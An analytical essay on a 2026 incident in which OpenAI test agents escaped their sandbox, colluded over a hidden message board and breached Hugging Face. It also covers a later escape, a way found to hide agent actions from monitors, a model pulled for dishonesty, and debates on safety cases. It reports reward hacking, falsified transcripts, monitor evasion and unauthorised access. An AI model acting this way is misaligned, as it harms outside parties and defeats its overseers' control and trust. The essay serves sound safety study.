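According to OpenAI's technical account, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

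Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and its staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day. They stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and locked away the research model.

### What OpenAI could have predicted

Nobody at OpenAI predicted the agents' actions, some of which relied on previously unknown software flaws. But the general kind of behavior was familiar. A decade earlier, OpenAI had published an example of reward hacking in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

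OpenAI also had more specific warnings. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message for other agents. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents exchanging messages through the package store, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warnings and failed to act on them.

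So the more important mistake was relying on a false belief about a property of the sandbox, that an agent inside it could not reach the internet. OpenAI had evidence against this belief about six weeks before the attack, and didn't need to foresee any step of the breach to know that it was false.

OpenAI also relied on the agents' isolation from each other, the kind of defence that Carlsmith had hoped might work against somewhat superhuman systems. The agents found a private channel, divided up the work and assigned each other tasks, though they were not trying to take over anything. They often got in each other's way, but Wijk and colleagues judge that together they achieved things that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in, although many recognised that it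 was outside their task and unethical. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

The agents also weren't independent. They ran on only two models, they all depended on the same package store, and each could read what the others had found. A safety plan that treated them as 1,200 separate chances of misconduct would have missed the common cause.

The early failures may have made the later ones more likely. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board was open, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. At least some of the cheating earned rewards, which strengthened the habit before OpenAI had learned from the small failures of May.

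### Why people could recover

OpenAI could end the incident because the agents were still running on its computers. Its engineers could stop the test, delete the accounts the agents had created and rebuild the machines. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords. Neither company could make copied private code secret again, so part of the harm was irreversible even though both companies recovered.

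The agents' goals also made recovery easier. They were trying to get a passing score, and many took part in experiments that could have ended their own runs so that the others could learn something. An agent focused on survival would have been unlikely to volunteer.

But detection played a limited part in ending the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm. Wijk and colleagues say this was because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and because the attack had produced little that helped fool the scorer. The agents mostly stopped because their time ran out. If they had been pursuing a goal that lasted beyond the test, the same 11 days would have given them a long head start.

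Investigators can trust the physical evidence after most engineering failures, but here some agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, and they didn't alter their written reasoning, which made the events much easier to reconstruct. A system trying to deceive its developers would have had good reason to falsify its reasoning too.

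The outside investigation was also narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say they noted any important removal in the text. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

### Whether the corrections worked

OpenAI's first correction failed within days. The agents overloaded the package store on 4 July. Over the next two days, engineers rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and unintentionally erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet. The engineers had repaired the software without understanding what the agents were doing with it.

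The second correction was much larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the breach and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors.

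OpenAI calculated that its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software around its models in ordinary products could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in this test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident, using the kinds of behaviour that occurred in it, so the monitor might miss a future system that behaves differently.

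A hundredfold improvement can also be too little when there are many agents. Suppose better safeguards cut each agent's chance of breaking out from one in 100 to one in 10,000. In a test with 10,000 independent agents, there is still a 63% chance that at least one breaks out. If that agent can tell the others how, they may no longer need to find a way out themselves.

On 20 September another research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

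During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its new defences. The agents escaped from their sandboxes and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training on 1 October, this time without live internet access. It said the agents had found no easy route out that also hid their activity from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

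The corrections did not prevent another escape in September, about ten weeks after the breach. That escape did far less reported harm, and the response to it was quicker and more serious than the response to the warnings of May and June. This is progress, though two incidents are too few to show a trend. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to assess after such incidents whether a developer's planned changes would address the root causes. The failed repair of early July is a good reason to do this.

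The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safeguards can work. OpenAI had planned to release it as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in September after finding a problem in internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission.

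However, the result is also evidence against the assumption that alignment improves with each version, because one kind of risk had grown within a month. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model again. If it keeps retraining until a model passes the tests, it may select one whose faults the tests miss, as *Putting up Bumpers* warned.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

On 27 June, in practice, a test continued unless somebody had a good enough reason to stop it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Requiring a safety case reverses the default, because the people running a system don't run it unless they can make that argument.

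The reversal matters most when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, because not knowing is then a reason not to run it. OpenAI now applies the same rule to its most serious security alerts. If the staff on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They would probably have paused the test in June under this rule, since the alert was real.

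On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the paper calls an "aspirational north star", but it says that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

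To follow the guidelines, developers would mainly need to show that training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't get out, and that monitors would notice if it tried. They would also store records of the agents' actions where nobody could alter them, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and have urgent alerts pause a run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

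Much depends on who decides whether a case is good enough. Under OpenAI's proposal, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run, but all three work for the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and doubts that even approval from all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, in whose view OpenAI has only partly shifted the burden of proof. Heelan thinks the company still treats its training as something that must happen, with as few incidents as it can manage. He says other businesses expect a guarantee that OpenAI's agents won't interfere with them, and that if this makes training hard, OpenAI has to solve that problem.

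Safety cases can't meet a zero-failure standard, and their proponents don't claim they can. Even the standard for airliners allows rare failures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is "safe enough", meaning it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks for a reasoned argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

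Testing alone would provide only weak evidence that escapes are rare. If OpenAI trained its models for 100 days without an escape, then by the 3/T rule the 95% upper bound on the escape rate would be three per 100 days, or about 11 a year. This bound assumes that the models don't become better at escaping.

Clymer and colleagues list four kinds of argument that a developer could use instead. A system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, its developers may have strong enough controls, it may be trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers may vouch for it. The first argument is the most reassuring, and it probably covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which could do serious damage but had no decisive strategic advantage. By the first critical try, that argument no longer holds, and people would have to rely on arguments from control and trustworthiness. In 2026,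 OpenAI's controls failed in July and September, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests of trustworthiness.

If 50 training runs each had a safety case with an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one case was seriously flawed would be about 39%. That risk might be acceptable for systems that people can switch off and repair, but for a system that could take over, people would need far better safety arguments than anyone has yet produced for an AI model.

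OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly distinguishes recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones by giving priority to severe risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". But it also requires a risk to be measurable, and some of the risks that worry Yudkowsky most might appear only once it was no longer safe to measure them.

By 1 December, OpenAI's leaders had gone further and proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The main measure would be perplexity, a score calculated from a model's loss, together with other tests. Developers can forecast perplexity well, but it is as poor a warning of dangerous abilities as loss is,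 and OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that it doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore prove that it had met such a standard without showing that its model was safe. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Whether safety measures make the final failure worse

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety measures may increase the danger. They assume that AI systems will inevitably fail, that a more powerful system will probably do more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions are true, safety measures will probably make the eventual failure worse, just as equipment that helps a climber get higher makes an inevitable fall worse.

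The argument can hold even if the risk shrinks fast enough that failure isn't inevitable. Suppose that a poorly protected system fails early and harms 200 people, while a well-protected one has only a 10% chance of ever failing but would harm 5 million people if it did. The expected harm is 200 people for the poorly protected system and 500,000 for the well-protected one. Safeguards would have to cut the chance of failure below one in 25,000 for the well-protected system to have the lower expected harm.

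This comparison leaves out what happens after the early failure. If developers repair the poorly protected system and then build the powerful one, they still face the later risk, with worse safeguards. If the powerful system then has a 50% chance of failing, the expected number of people harmed is about 2.5 million, five times as high as with good safeguards. An early failure is worth having only if it stops development or teaches people enough to bring the later risk below the 10% expected with good safeguards. The argument therefore depends on what people do after a failure, which its three assumptions don't determine.

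OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. It changed little after the sightings in May, rebuilt one service after the overload in July, and made large changes only after its agents had broken into another company. When a much smaller escape followed, it stopped its most important training for 11 days. So a serious failure taught the company to take small ones seriously. But better safeguards were also its reason for resuming the training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) admits that its new requirements slow down releases, but says they give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Cappelen and his colleagues might reply that such safeguards let a company keep building more powerful AI, just as the climber keeps getting higher.

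The second assumption is about power, but the harm a system can do depends on how its power compares with the world's defences, which safety work can also strengthen. While attacking OpenAI's defences in September, the company's own agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program that much of the internet uses. Brotli's developers have released corrected versions, so everyone who installs them is a little better protected against the next system that escapes.

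### Whether anyone should cause a failure as a warning

Yampolskiy's *Against Purposeful Artificial Intelligence Failures* argues against deliberately causing AI accidents to warn the public. Someone might be tempted to cause a small one if people respond only to failures that hurt somebody. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to fail anyway, and his 2016 timeline collected examples of accidents.

The obvious moral objection to arranging a small accident is that the people hurt would not have agreed to take part. The practical objection is that you have to know the accident will stay small. The designers of Castle Bravo badly underestimated their bomb, and OpenAI expected a routine test of hacking skills. A person who claims that nobody can predict what a powerful system will do can't also promise that it will do only a little damage.

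A staged accident might not work as a warning. If people found out that somebody had planned it, they could dismiss it as a trick and might be slower to believe a real accident later. If they didn't find out, they might conclude that such accidents are tolerable because they had survived one.

The best argument for deliberately causing a failure is that genuine warnings may come too late. After the Hugging Face breach, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. That could be true if later systems learn to hide what they do. But in 2026 too few people acted on the warnings they already had, so one more accident would have added little. OpenAI had seen the first signs of the July breach in May, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

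People can learn from failures that hurt nobody. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Investigators would then have many more cases to study without outsiders being harmed first. Developers can also deliberately provoke failures in closed tests, as OpenAI did in September, although ExploitGym was also meant to be a closed test. Such testing is quite different from releasing a faulty system to frighten the public.
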